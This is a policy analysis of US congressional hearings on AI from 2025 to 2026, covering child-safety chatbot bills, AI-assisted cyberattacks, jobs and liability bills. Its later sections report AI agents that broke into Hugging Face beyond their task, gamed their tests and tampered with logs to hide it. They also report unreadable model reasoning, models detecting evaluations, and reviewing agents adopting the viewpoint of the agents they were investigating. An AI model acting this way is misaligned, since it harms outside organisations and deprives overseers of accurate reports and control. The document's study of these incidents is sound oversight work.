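The two chambers disagree mainly about the duty of care. The House bill calls for "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Blackburn and Blumenthal opposed it as too weak. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which included "family accounts" to let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum's *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson then signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until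 after the November election.

Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that age verification and blanket bans have already proved ineffective for social media. Ambrose prefers parental controls, but Doe had used them, along with screen limits, and they had not protected her son.

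The reach of a ban on companions also depends heavily on how it defines "companion". Character.AI plainly sold companionship, but Adam Raine began by using a chatbot for help with homework. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes companies trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

Blumenthal's comparison with faulty brakes is a stronger basis for the lawsuits Hawley wanted than Hawley's own account of deliberate cruelty. A family suing over a defective product may need to show only that the design was unsafe, whereas prosecutors usually have to show what people at the company knew. That will be difficult if the harmful behaviour came out of training and surprised them.

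### Did anyone connect the harm to controlling AI?

Raine thought parental controls would miss the main problem, because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way it had talked to his son either. He said chatbots needed "some sense of morality built into them", and argued that OpenAI could do this because ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political subjects. Britt said she completely agreed.

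Raine had identified the central difficulty, but his example concerns an easier task, since a company can block a topic fairly well. It is much harder to train a model to recognise danger behind an innocent-looking question, stay in the conversation and guide someone towards help, and to do this every time for months. Blocking all talk of suicide might also turn away a teenager who was asking for help.

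Four of the seven senators, Hawley, Blumenthal, Klobuchar and Blackburn, had attended the July 2023 hearing at which Stuart Russell described the King Midas problem of badly chosen objectives. A chatbot that is trained to win approval and then validates a child's worst thoughts is a clear example of that problem, but no senator drew the connection. The senators also didn't take up Raine's allegation that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week, although William Saunders had told Blumenthal a year earlier that the company let release dates limit its testing.

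Hawley and Blumenthal were also interested in the wider problem, and later that month they introduced a separate bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. When they pressed for a vote on it a year later, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Raine's testimony would have supported that claim well, but the recent incidents they cited involved AI agents hacking into websites.

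## December 2025 to June 2026: cyberattacks, jobs and the White House plan

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers backed by the Chinese state were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Over the next nine months, AI became much better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and several committees questioned witnesses about this progress. The table lists four hearings and a less formal roundtable.

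| Date | Session | Witnesses or guests | What leading models could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Logan Graham (Anthropic), Royal Hansen (Google), Eddy Zervigon (Quantum XChange), Michael Coates (Seven Hill Ventures) | Do most of the work in a real espionage campaign |
| 14 January 2026 | House Science subcommittee | Michael Kratsios (White House) | Much as in December |
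| 16 April 2026 | House Oversight subcommittee roundtable | Executives, academics and policy experts, including Mark Beall | Anthropic's new model, Mythos, could find serious flaws that nobody had noticed |
| 4 June 2026 | House cybersecurity subcommittee | Sandra Joyce (Google), Chris Meserole (Frontier Model Forum), Jack Cable (Corridor), Matthew Guariglia (Electronic Frontier Foundation) | Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out an attack from start to finish |
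| 11 June 2026 | Senate Banking | David Feith (Hudson Institute), Sarah Myers West (AI Now Institute) and two others | As on 4 June |

### Questions about an AI-run attack

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify about the campaign. It wanted Dario Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), but instead heard from Graham, who led the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models.

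Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham gave three reasons, according to the official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The hackers hid where they were connecting from, split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, and deceived Claude about what it was doing. As Magaziner described the deception, they had asked the model to help them protect themselves, and its answers revealed the weaknesses they wanted to attack. He thought any request like that should set off "an instant flag".

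His summary was right, but the flag would not work well. Security teams ask for this kind of help all the time. If one such request in 1,000 came from an attacker (an invented figure), the flag would raise 999 false alarms for every real one, and a hacker who had split up the work might never trigger it. A company has to look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead. Magaziner had asked how Anthropic could detect such attacks faster, but he interrupted Graham before he got to that point.

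Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said that automated checks had prompted a human investigation. Luttrell then asked what would happen if AI removed people from the process, given that Anthropic had needed people to catch the hackers. It was a good follow-up, and Graham answered only that he was optimistic about using AI for defence. But Luttrell also wondered whether the hackers were "sleeping inside the program now", and Graham had to explain that they had used Claude as customers and had not broken into Anthropic. Luttrell apologised, then made the sound point that AI lets two or three people do the work of hundreds.

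Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, linked the attack to President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Blocking those sales would not have prevented this attack, because the hackers used an American model that Anthropic itself was running. Coates, a cybersecurity investor, made a better argument, that Anthropic can add safeguards to Claude but not to a Chinese model that has become just as capable. Magaziner also called the H200 a "next generation" chip, although Nvidia was already selling a better one.

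Two Republicans, Josh Brecheen and Dale Strong, asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security was working with Anthropic and how much the department could see of such attacks. He could not say. The questions were sensible, but a federal official would have been better placed to answer them, and none was on the panel.

Members did not take up that month's best evidence about what AI could do. Coates described a new study in which an AI agent tested a live network for weaknesses and beat nine out of ten professionals. He also wrote that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, while attackers could exploit known flaws on a mass scale in a median of five days. Faster AI attacks would make that gap more dangerous. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, understood that AI's abilities would keep growing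 and said they had no obvious ceiling. But he spent much of his later questioning on quantum computers, which were also on the agenda.

### The White House on hypothetical harms

Four weeks later, Kratsios defended the White House's AI plan before Jay Obernolte's subcommittee. Obernolte and Brian Babin both mentioned AI-enabled cyberattacks in their opening statements, but none of the 22 members who spoke in turn asked about such attacks, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

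George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about a more distant risk, recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. He thought it "probably irresponsible not to have a plan" for this. Kratsios said the government should fund research on it but should not regulate "hypothetical harms that have not been proven in any demonstrable way". Whitesides replied, "We'll see," and used his last minute to criticise cuts to science funding.

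Whitesides had asked about the right issue when many people still thought it was far off, but he could have pressed Kratsios on what would count as proof. In June 2025, Jack Clark had given another House committee measurements of how much Claude sped up part of the work of training AI models. They showed that the first step toward AI escaping control was no longer hypothetical, though they did not prove that it would happen. Later in the Kratsios hearing, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow", but he then turned to state AI laws without asking Kratsios about it.

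Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, proposed that developers describe how they had tested their models in standard documents, which she compared to nutrition labels. Kratsios replied that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on testing a handful of frontier models, because most businesses would use smaller ones adapted to particular jobs. He was probably right about what most businesses would use, but the most capable models are the most likely to have a new and dangerous ability, and a flaw that one of them finds can affect people who have never used AI. McBride agreed with his goals and did not raise this point. Less than five months later, President Trump ordered officials to develop classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities.

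Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist who has designed chips, asked the most technically informed questions. He wanted the federal government to help settle how AI agents would communicate, since at least six sets of standards were competing. He said that when one person's agent makes a deal with another's, the first question should be "Who authorized you?", and that each agent should have a legally traceable human behind it. Kratsios said his staff had just been discussing the same thing.

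Foster then asked how the government would stop hostile users from renting chips anonymously. He mentioned confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip processes it, so that the data centre's owner cannot read it. Kratsios said officials could see who applied for an export licence. Foster pointed out that a customer could claim to be developing drugs while making nerve agents. Checking a customer's name, which Microsoft had proposed to senators in 2023, would not reveal the deception.

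Two California Democrats raised harm that had already happened. Zoe Lofgren asked whether federal agencies were still using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had produced sexual images of children. Laura Friedman read out antisemitic posts that Grok had written in 2025. As evidence of Musk's influence, she quoted Grok's statement that his "recent tweaks" had changed its behaviour. This proves little, like ChatGPT's explanation of itself to Blumenthal in 2023. She also quoted Musk's announcement that xAI had just changed Grok, which was better evidence. Kratsios said he had no part in buying Grok.

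### A quieter conversation in April

By April, Anthropic had announced Mythos and was limiting it to selected customers because it was so good at hacking. The House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable that month drew little attention, as Congress was busy with surveillance powers and the war with Iran. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes many members openly worrying about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might lead to humanity's destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models work.

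Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set common-sense limits. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might refuse to let American forces take lethal action because it judged the action immoral. This is also a fear of losing control, and it raises the hard alignment question of how to build a system that rejects a criminal's orders but obeys a lawful commander's. The account does not record anyone asking that question.

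These remarks were blunter than most at the formal hearings, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Ogles had said on camera in December that if the country got AI wrong, "we are screwed". The account also focuses on the most dramatic moments. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, mostly praised the technology and asked how districts could attract AI companies.

Members asked more practical questions at a closed briefing from Anthropic that spring, and at least some seemed to be following the newest model closely. According to an attendee quoted by CyberScoop, they asked how to preserve America's lead in computing power, whether the federal government was using Mythos, and where the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for protecting networks, stood on the matter.

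### Who decides whether a model is safe to release?

Ogles held a public hearing on 4 June, two days after Trump's order on advanced models, which included a voluntary system for giving the government early access to them. In the transcript by Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Magaziner praised Anthropic for giving the government and major companies time to strengthen their defences before a wider release. He then asked what would have happened if the company had simply released Mythos or sold it to the highest bidder. He said that under a voluntary system the country was still "just crossing our fingers", and asked whether testing should be mandatory.

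Cable, whose company helps programmers avoid security flaws, preferred a voluntary system. He said open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the best ones, so attackers would soon have similar tools. Magaziner answered that a head start had been valuable, because large banks had told him Mythos had found thousands of flaws they did not know about. In his second round he asked which agency should do the testing. Meserole, whose organisation represents six leading AI companies, recommended building on the expertise of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Magaziner's questions showed a much better understanding than his suggestion of an instant flag in December.

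A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. Cable testified that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with Mythos and that only 90 of them, or 6 percent, had been fixed. Mythos had been public knowledge for about two months. At that pace, programmers would fix 270, or 18 percent, in six months. Magaziner did not ask about this, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, raised the problem of slow repairs, asking how a rural hospital or water district could keep up when a large company might quickly turn thousands of AI-found flaws into repairs. Cable said software makers should prevent the flaws in the first place, which would help in the long run but would not fix the 1,410 still open.

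Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about AI used for cyber defense. She wanted to know "who is responsible under current law" if an AI system protecting a city's water supply mistakes a healthy computer for a hacked one, shuts it down and causes a failure. Guariglia, a specialist in surveillance, did not know, and he was not sure what recourse the community would have. Ramirez had identified a gap in the testimony, though a product liability lawyer might have been able to fill it.

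Joyce corrected an assumption behind much of the discussion by explaining that criminals did not need a model like Mythos to write a program with AI that exploited an unknown flaw. Google had found some who did it with a weaker model, using software they had built to guide its work. Ogles understood the point and asked about "jailbroken" models, which criminals have manipulated or altered to bypass their safeguards. Joyce said that sellers advertised them for as little as $99 a month, although some of the offers were scams.

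*ICYMI* (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee's own summary, quotes the Republicans' questions but leaves out Magaziner's and Ramirez's, so anyone relying on it would miss the argument over mandatory testing.

### Jobs and borrowed money

Most questions about work in this period concerned training. At the January hearing, five members asked Kratsios how schools, colleges or teachers could prepare people to use AI. Training helps workers if AI changes their jobs, but much less if it eliminates them. Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, called AI a "cognitive layer" built on top of the internet and thought people had good reason to worry. He asked directly whether AI was "replacing the purpose of work as we know it". Kratsios said AI would let workers do their jobs better and spend more time on demanding tasks, and Begich yielded without a follow-up question.

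Some of the best evidence on jobs came from the cybersecurity hearing in June. Cable said that the most productive software engineers now directed groups of AI agents instead of writing code, and that Google reported that AI wrote 75 percent of its new code. No member asked him what this meant for programmers' jobs. That is understandable at a hearing on security, but he had just described a skilled profession changing within about a year.

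A week later, Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee that the country had to prepare for job losses from AI before knowing how large they would be. She proposed taxing AI to pay for free education and apprenticeships. Her published questions, in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security* (2026), were about chip exports and debt rather than jobs. She explained that AI companies borrow from private credit funds, which borrow from banks, so a collapse in AI could hurt people who had never invested in it. Myers West agreed and warned of lost pensions, layoffs and a freeze on credit.

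Warren described this chain clearly, and it fell within her committee's responsibilities. But Myers West meant layoffs that would follow if AI companies failed, while the layoffs in Warren's opening statement would follow if AI worked well enough to replace people. Which danger is greater depends partly on what the models can do and what customers will pay for it, and Warren did not ask about either. She finished by asking each witness whether the government should bail out AI companies. Two said no, and the other two avoided a direct answer.

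IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) reports that other senators also focused on chips and the economy. Several Republicans argued that tight restrictions on American companies could help Chinese competitors.

### Current models and future ones

By the spring of 2026, House members were generally asking about current models. The December hearing dealt with an attack three months old, and in June members discussed a model announced two months earlier. They were less interested in what would come next. Meserole told the June hearing that the latest models' hacking abilities matched forecasts made more than a year earlier. He said AI had caught policymakers off guard three times in three or four years, with ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Mythos, and that for experts "none of those things came as a surprise".

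Ogles agreed that Congress moved slowly and needed information faster, but he did not ask what the forecasts were for 2027. Samuel Hammond had given another House subcommittee such a forecast in September 2025, and it proved accurate. The June questions were also mostly about people using AI to attack others. Ramirez asked about an AI system making a mistake, but nobody asked about an agent breaking into a computer its operators never told it to attack. In July, AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

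## September 2026: senators question witnesses about AI agents that broke into other systems

On 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on incidents involving "rogue" AI agents, meaning agents that do things nobody authorised. The incidents included the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. Hawley chaired the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, and at least eight senators spoke. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists the witnesses, who included Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Paul Ohm, who teaches law at Georgetown University, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial equipment from hackers, were also witnesses. The fifth was Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI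 researcher who had refused to sign the company's agreement not to criticise it.

Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, who declined. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the invitation had arrived on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. The short notice may explain Altman's absence, though the spokesperson did not say so. Hawley had also sent Altman 16 questions about the breach, with answers due on 1 October, the day after the hearing.

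### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Painter testified that it launched about 10,000 of them and that roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those 1,200 eventually took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

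The agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with the logs. Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that an agent can go rogue without malice, by pursuing its assigned goal through forbidden methods. This resembles the King Midas problem that Stuart Russell described to senators in 2023. However, Kokotajlo testified that the agents knew their actions were outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway.

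Having many agents made it more likely that at least one would cause trouble. Suppose each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance (an invented figure) of starting a scheme like this. If 10,000 agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent. If the agents can message each other, that one may be able to recruit the rest.

Senators knew these details because OpenAI had chosen to share them. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They published a 91-page report in August, and Platformer noted that nothing had required OpenAI to make so much public. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), Kokotajlo complained that METR could investigate only one of several rogue swarms, at least one of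 which had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs.

Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. It disclosed in late July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during similar tests, according to Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) raised the question of whether the leading companies had all crossed the same threshold of ability. Senators had several real incidents to discuss in September, eight months after Michael Kratsios of the White House told House members that the government should not regulate "hypothetical harms".

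### Hawley's argument that an agent is a product

Hawley wanted to know who should pay for the damage agents cause, and his rule was "if you break it, you pay for it." He called agents a product and said that if a company made one recklessly, and it crashed a hospital emergency room or shut down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible.

The comparison is useful because OpenAI decided how many agents to run and how to contain them, while Hugging Face had no say in either decision. A company that has to pay for damage has a reason to spend money on containment, even if Congress doesn't tell it which methods to use. Hawley said he was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction, but his argument for making a company pay for a hospital's broken computers doesn't depend on the answer.

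LawAI, a legal research group, had already advised Senate leaders in 2023 to make clear that AI systems are products under liability law. Hawley had supported a right to sue AI companies since Altman's first hearing.

Hawley treated two rules as one. "If you break it, you pay for it" describes strict liability, under which a victim must show that the agent caused the damage but not that the company was careless. A rule against reckless design requires the victim to show that the company knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk, which is much harder. If an agent caused damage despite every reasonable precaution by the company, the company would pay under the first rule but not the second.

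Ohm proposed strict liability for a narrower group of cases, in which an agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach would probably not qualify. For other harm, he thought existing state laws on negligence and defective products could help, as could laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. He told Liu that relying on them would produce "a lot of confusing case law", so a clear statute would be better.

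Product law also fits this breach poorly because it mainly deals with things companies sell. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and Hugging Face was not the customer. The law on escaped wild animals is a closer comparison. Courts generally make the keeper pay for the harm the animal does, however good the fence was, and the keeper's liability doesn't depend on a sale.

### Who intended the break-in?

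A person who knowingly broke into another organisation's computers as the agents did would have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ohm told senators that such laws may not apply to a company whose agent acted on its own, because prosecutors must prove intent.

A company can be guilty of a crime, but usually only if particular employees had wrongful intent, according to an article on Mondaq. The employees who started OpenAI's test presumably intended to run a test. The agents planned the break-in, but the law does not treat them as capable of criminal intent. A prosecutor might therefore show exactly how the break-in happened and still find nobody to convict.

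Hawley had recognized this problem before Ohm testified. The day before the hearing, he announced plans for a bill to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use agents to commit crimes. The users are easier to deal with, because someone who tells an agent to rob a bank intends the robbery. For the companies, a law has to specify what they should have known or done, and Hawley's bill is an attempt to do so.

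### When nobody can trace the harm or repair it

Strict liability would not help a hospital that could not identify the source of an attack, because it would not know whom to sue. The agents at OpenAI spent days covering up their cheating, and better hackers might hide an entire attack. Common Dreams quoted two experts who said that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

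The size of the harm also matters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it has. In an invented example, a company could spend $1 billion a year to cut the annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. This would prevent $9 billion of expected damage a year, so society should want the company to do it. But if the company's assets are worth only $100 billion, the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only $900 million a year, so it would save money by taking the risk. If victims could trace only half of such disasters to the company, the reduction would be $450 million.

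When harm is hard to trace, courts can correct for that by awarding larger damages to the victims who do win, and the law can require insurance. Neither measure helps if people permanently lose control of an AI system, because it may then be impossible to enforce a judgment. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley's letter to Altman had promised to investigate "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". His main remedy at the hearing would work much better for a hacked bank than for that risk.

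The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures as a basis for regulation. By that standard, asking who pays is too narrow. Hawley did better in his letter, where he requested internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI's decisions, which would help explain why the safeguards failed.

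### Incident reports and federal tests

Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought liability alone would leave a gap. He worried that policymakers did not know how many incidents had occurred, because companies might never report many of them. Ohm said no law required AI companies to report when hackers compromised their most advanced models or hostile groups exploited them, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

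Kim's concern is also relevant to Hawley's proposal. A company that might have to pay for an accident has a reason to keep quiet, since anything it publishes could become evidence against it. OpenAI published its technical report in August, and on 29 September an advocacy group sued it in California over the breach, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A duty to report would make silence riskier and keep the most open company from looking more dangerous than the others merely because it disclosed more.

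Kim said the country could not rely on voluntary commitments, a day after AI executives at the White House signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Incident reporting concerned members of both parties. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses what Congress could do about sharing information and reporting incidents, although she also talked about fraud and harm to children.

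Gaudette showed why quick reports might help defenders. He said a human attacker in Monterrey, Mexico, had followed an AI system's directions towards a water company's controls, and the system had rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the company had changed its default passwords. This was ordinary misuse, but a warning could help other utilities whether a criminal or a rogue agent was responsible. Gaudette said AI was making attacks faster and easier, not creating new kinds, and that many small American utilities lacked the staff and money to watch their networks.

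Richard Blumenthal promoted the bill he and Hawley had introduced a year earlier to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI. The Department of Energy would run it and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, hostile governments turning AI systems into weapons, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or jobs. The programme would therefore cover very different problems. A laboratory can test whether an agent tries to escape more easily than it can test how a model will affect the labour market.

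The Hugging Face breach also raises two practical difficulties for Blumenthal's plan. First, the breach happened during a test, and Axios reported that companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, so a federal laboratory would need better containment than OpenAI had. Second, the agents had undergone some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests, Kokotajlo said, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good score might mean only that the model had detected the test.

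Hobbhahn proposed that qualified independent researchers work inside companies throughout development, with the same access as employees. They would have more chances to catch a problem than a laboratory that tests the finished model. His proposal could work alongside Blumenthal's bill, but press accounts do not mention any senator asking how to combine the two.

### Would Beijing tolerate rogue agents?

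Several senators worried that stricter rules would help China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because America might fall behind if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

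Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the assumption behind these remarks. He asked whether a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would suddenly let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy and society.

The challenge was a good one, because Beijing could have reason to restrain its own companies even if it didn't care about American safety. Agents that ignore instructions could threaten the Party's power too. If China has such reasons, Peters's dilemma is less severe than it sounds. The exchange also mixed up two kinds of competition, a confusion Mark Beall had warned House members about the year before. Scott's hostility to the Chinese Communist Party is a reason to want better AI than China has, but it doesn't show that an American company can control its agents.

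Gallego's argument has limits. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face either, so a government's dislike of rogue agents will not necessarily prevent them. China's controls on the public internet might do little about agents running privately inside a company. Chinese companies also release open-weight models that people can use anywhere. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got around the safeguards on one of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and obtained dangerous information about terrorism, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Beijing has much less power to punish users in other countries for doing this than users in China.

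Gallego therefore gave a reason to doubt that China would race without restraint, but no evidence that it would slow down if America did. Ernst also offered no evidence for her claim in the published accounts. American officials could learn more by discussing limits with China and working out how each side might check that the other was keeping to them.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

Gallego also asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, meaning that it had already happened. The year before, researchers studying an OpenAI model had found reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully follow. 葉 misreported the answer as a warning about the next 12 months.

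Reading a reasoning model's intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, is one of the best ways to find out what it is planning. But if training rewards a model only for the right final answer, nothing keeps the steps readable. The model may gradually start using abbreviations or odd combinations of words that help it solve problems but mean little to a person.

Gallego then asked how anyone could monitor or regulate such systems. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution. Companies could train other models to interpret the reasoning, but he called this "a very brittle solution".

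METR's investigation supports him. According to Semafor, its researchers had so much material to read that they used AI agents to analyse it, using $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. Some of these agents adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One reviewing agent suggested that another had overstated its concern about stolen credentials, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which referred to the message board where the rogue agents were plotting.

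Gallego based his second question on Hobbhahn's first answer, so this exchange is better evidence of understanding than a single prepared question would be. He was also concerned, according to 葉, that the industry had no universal kill switch. Nobody will use a kill switch in time unless they can tell that something is wrong. Hobbhahn had asked Congress to require readable reasoning for this reason, though readable reasoning may still be misleading.

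### Kokotajlo's warning about automated AI research

Kokotajlo said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards superintelligence and planned to reach it by automating AI research. AI already wrote almost all the code at such companies, and he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent. Hobbhahn said it could happen within two years.

There were about a thousand Hugging Face attackers, and Kokotajlo expected automated research to involve swarms hundreds of times larger. People would go from managing AI workers to acting like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, and they would depend on explanations written by the systems they were supposed to supervise. METR's trouble with its own AI analysts is a small-scale example of how that could go wrong.

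OpenAI and Anthropic were each estimated to use about half their compute for AI research and development. He suggested cutting this share to, for example, 10 percent, so that the rest could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. This would cut a company's compute for research and development by four-fifths and increase its compute for everything else by 80 percent.

The plan would be hard to enforce. Safety researchers also train models and run experiments, so a company could relabel ordinary research as safety work. A discovery that made experiments five times as efficient would cancel the cut. Inspectors would need to see how each company used its chips, which is partly why Kokotajlo also wanted companies to disclose how they divided their compute. But his proposal was much more precise than a general call to slow down, and it deserved questions about these details.

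Senators treated Kokotajlo's warning mainly as a question about China. Liu reports that the prospect of automated research led to the debate in which Peters and Ernst spoke. Ernst's objection applied better to the pause in Bernie Sanders's bill than to Kokotajlo's proposal that companies keep running AI but use less of their compute to improve it. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Kokotajlo also argued that slowing American companies could slow China's progress. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese companies copy American models.

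Liu, Roll Call and LaCasse don't mention any senator asking about the compute proposal. News stories leave out much of a two-hour hearing, so this is weaker evidence than a full transcript with no such question would be. But it fits the general focus on damage that agents had already done. Automated research may hurt nobody until something goes badly wrong, and until then there would be no damage to charge for under Hawley's product rule.

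Hawley attacked AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors. "No, to them colluding any further," he said. His distrust was reasonable, because companies could use an exemption to raise prices or shut out rivals, but they might also need one to agree to slow down together. Kokotajlo said Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all accepted the need to "pace the frontier" but had not meaningfully done so. If no company will slow down alone and the law prevents a joint agreement, the government would have to set the limit, as Kokotajlo had asked it to. The published accounts don't show Hawley connecting his opposition to the exemption with the need for a government limit.

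### The bills that followed

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that developers and operators could face criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. According to 葉, the bill would cover operators who knew their agent would recklessly cause damage, and developers who knew or should have known their agent was capable of hacking but failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

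The rule for developers partly answers Ohm's point about intent, because a prosecutor could show what the company should have known instead of proving that anyone intended the break-in. It is less strict than "if you break it, you pay for it", since a developer with reasonable safeguards could escape liability. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable when, as Axios reported, no company can guarantee containment. Murphy said executives might even go to prison, which could deter them more than a fine their company would pay.

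The table compares this bill with other proposals from around the same time.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | Stage by early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Announced 1 October |
| Energy Department testing programme | Hawley, Blumenthal | Test advanced AI for loss of control and other dangers | Introduced September 2025, with sponsors pressing for a vote |
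| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Nathaniel Moran | Let the government order shutdowns and require incident reports | Introduced July |
| Independent audit bill | Six House members from both parties | Require outside security audits of the most powerful models | Proposed July |
| CLAIM Act | Lori Trahan | Make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers | Draft released 7 October |

The Kill Switch Act comes closest to addressing Kim's concern about hidden incidents. Companies could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Under the separate audit bill, the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). An audit could find weak containment before an attack,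 while a lawsuit would expose it only afterwards.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Her bill deals with harm to third parties, such as Hugging Face in the July breach, which ordinary product claims by customers would miss. On the same day, Maria Cantwell published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Her committee had barely mentioned such risks in May 2025. IAPP thought Congress had little chance of passing any AI safety law before the November election.

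## How members differ in technical knowledge

Few of the 535 members of Congress have studied computing, and those who have disagree about AI. The best known of them in the House are Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu, Bill Foster and Don Beyer. Other members, many of them lawyers, have had to learn the subject in public, and some have learned a lot.

### Four members with technical training

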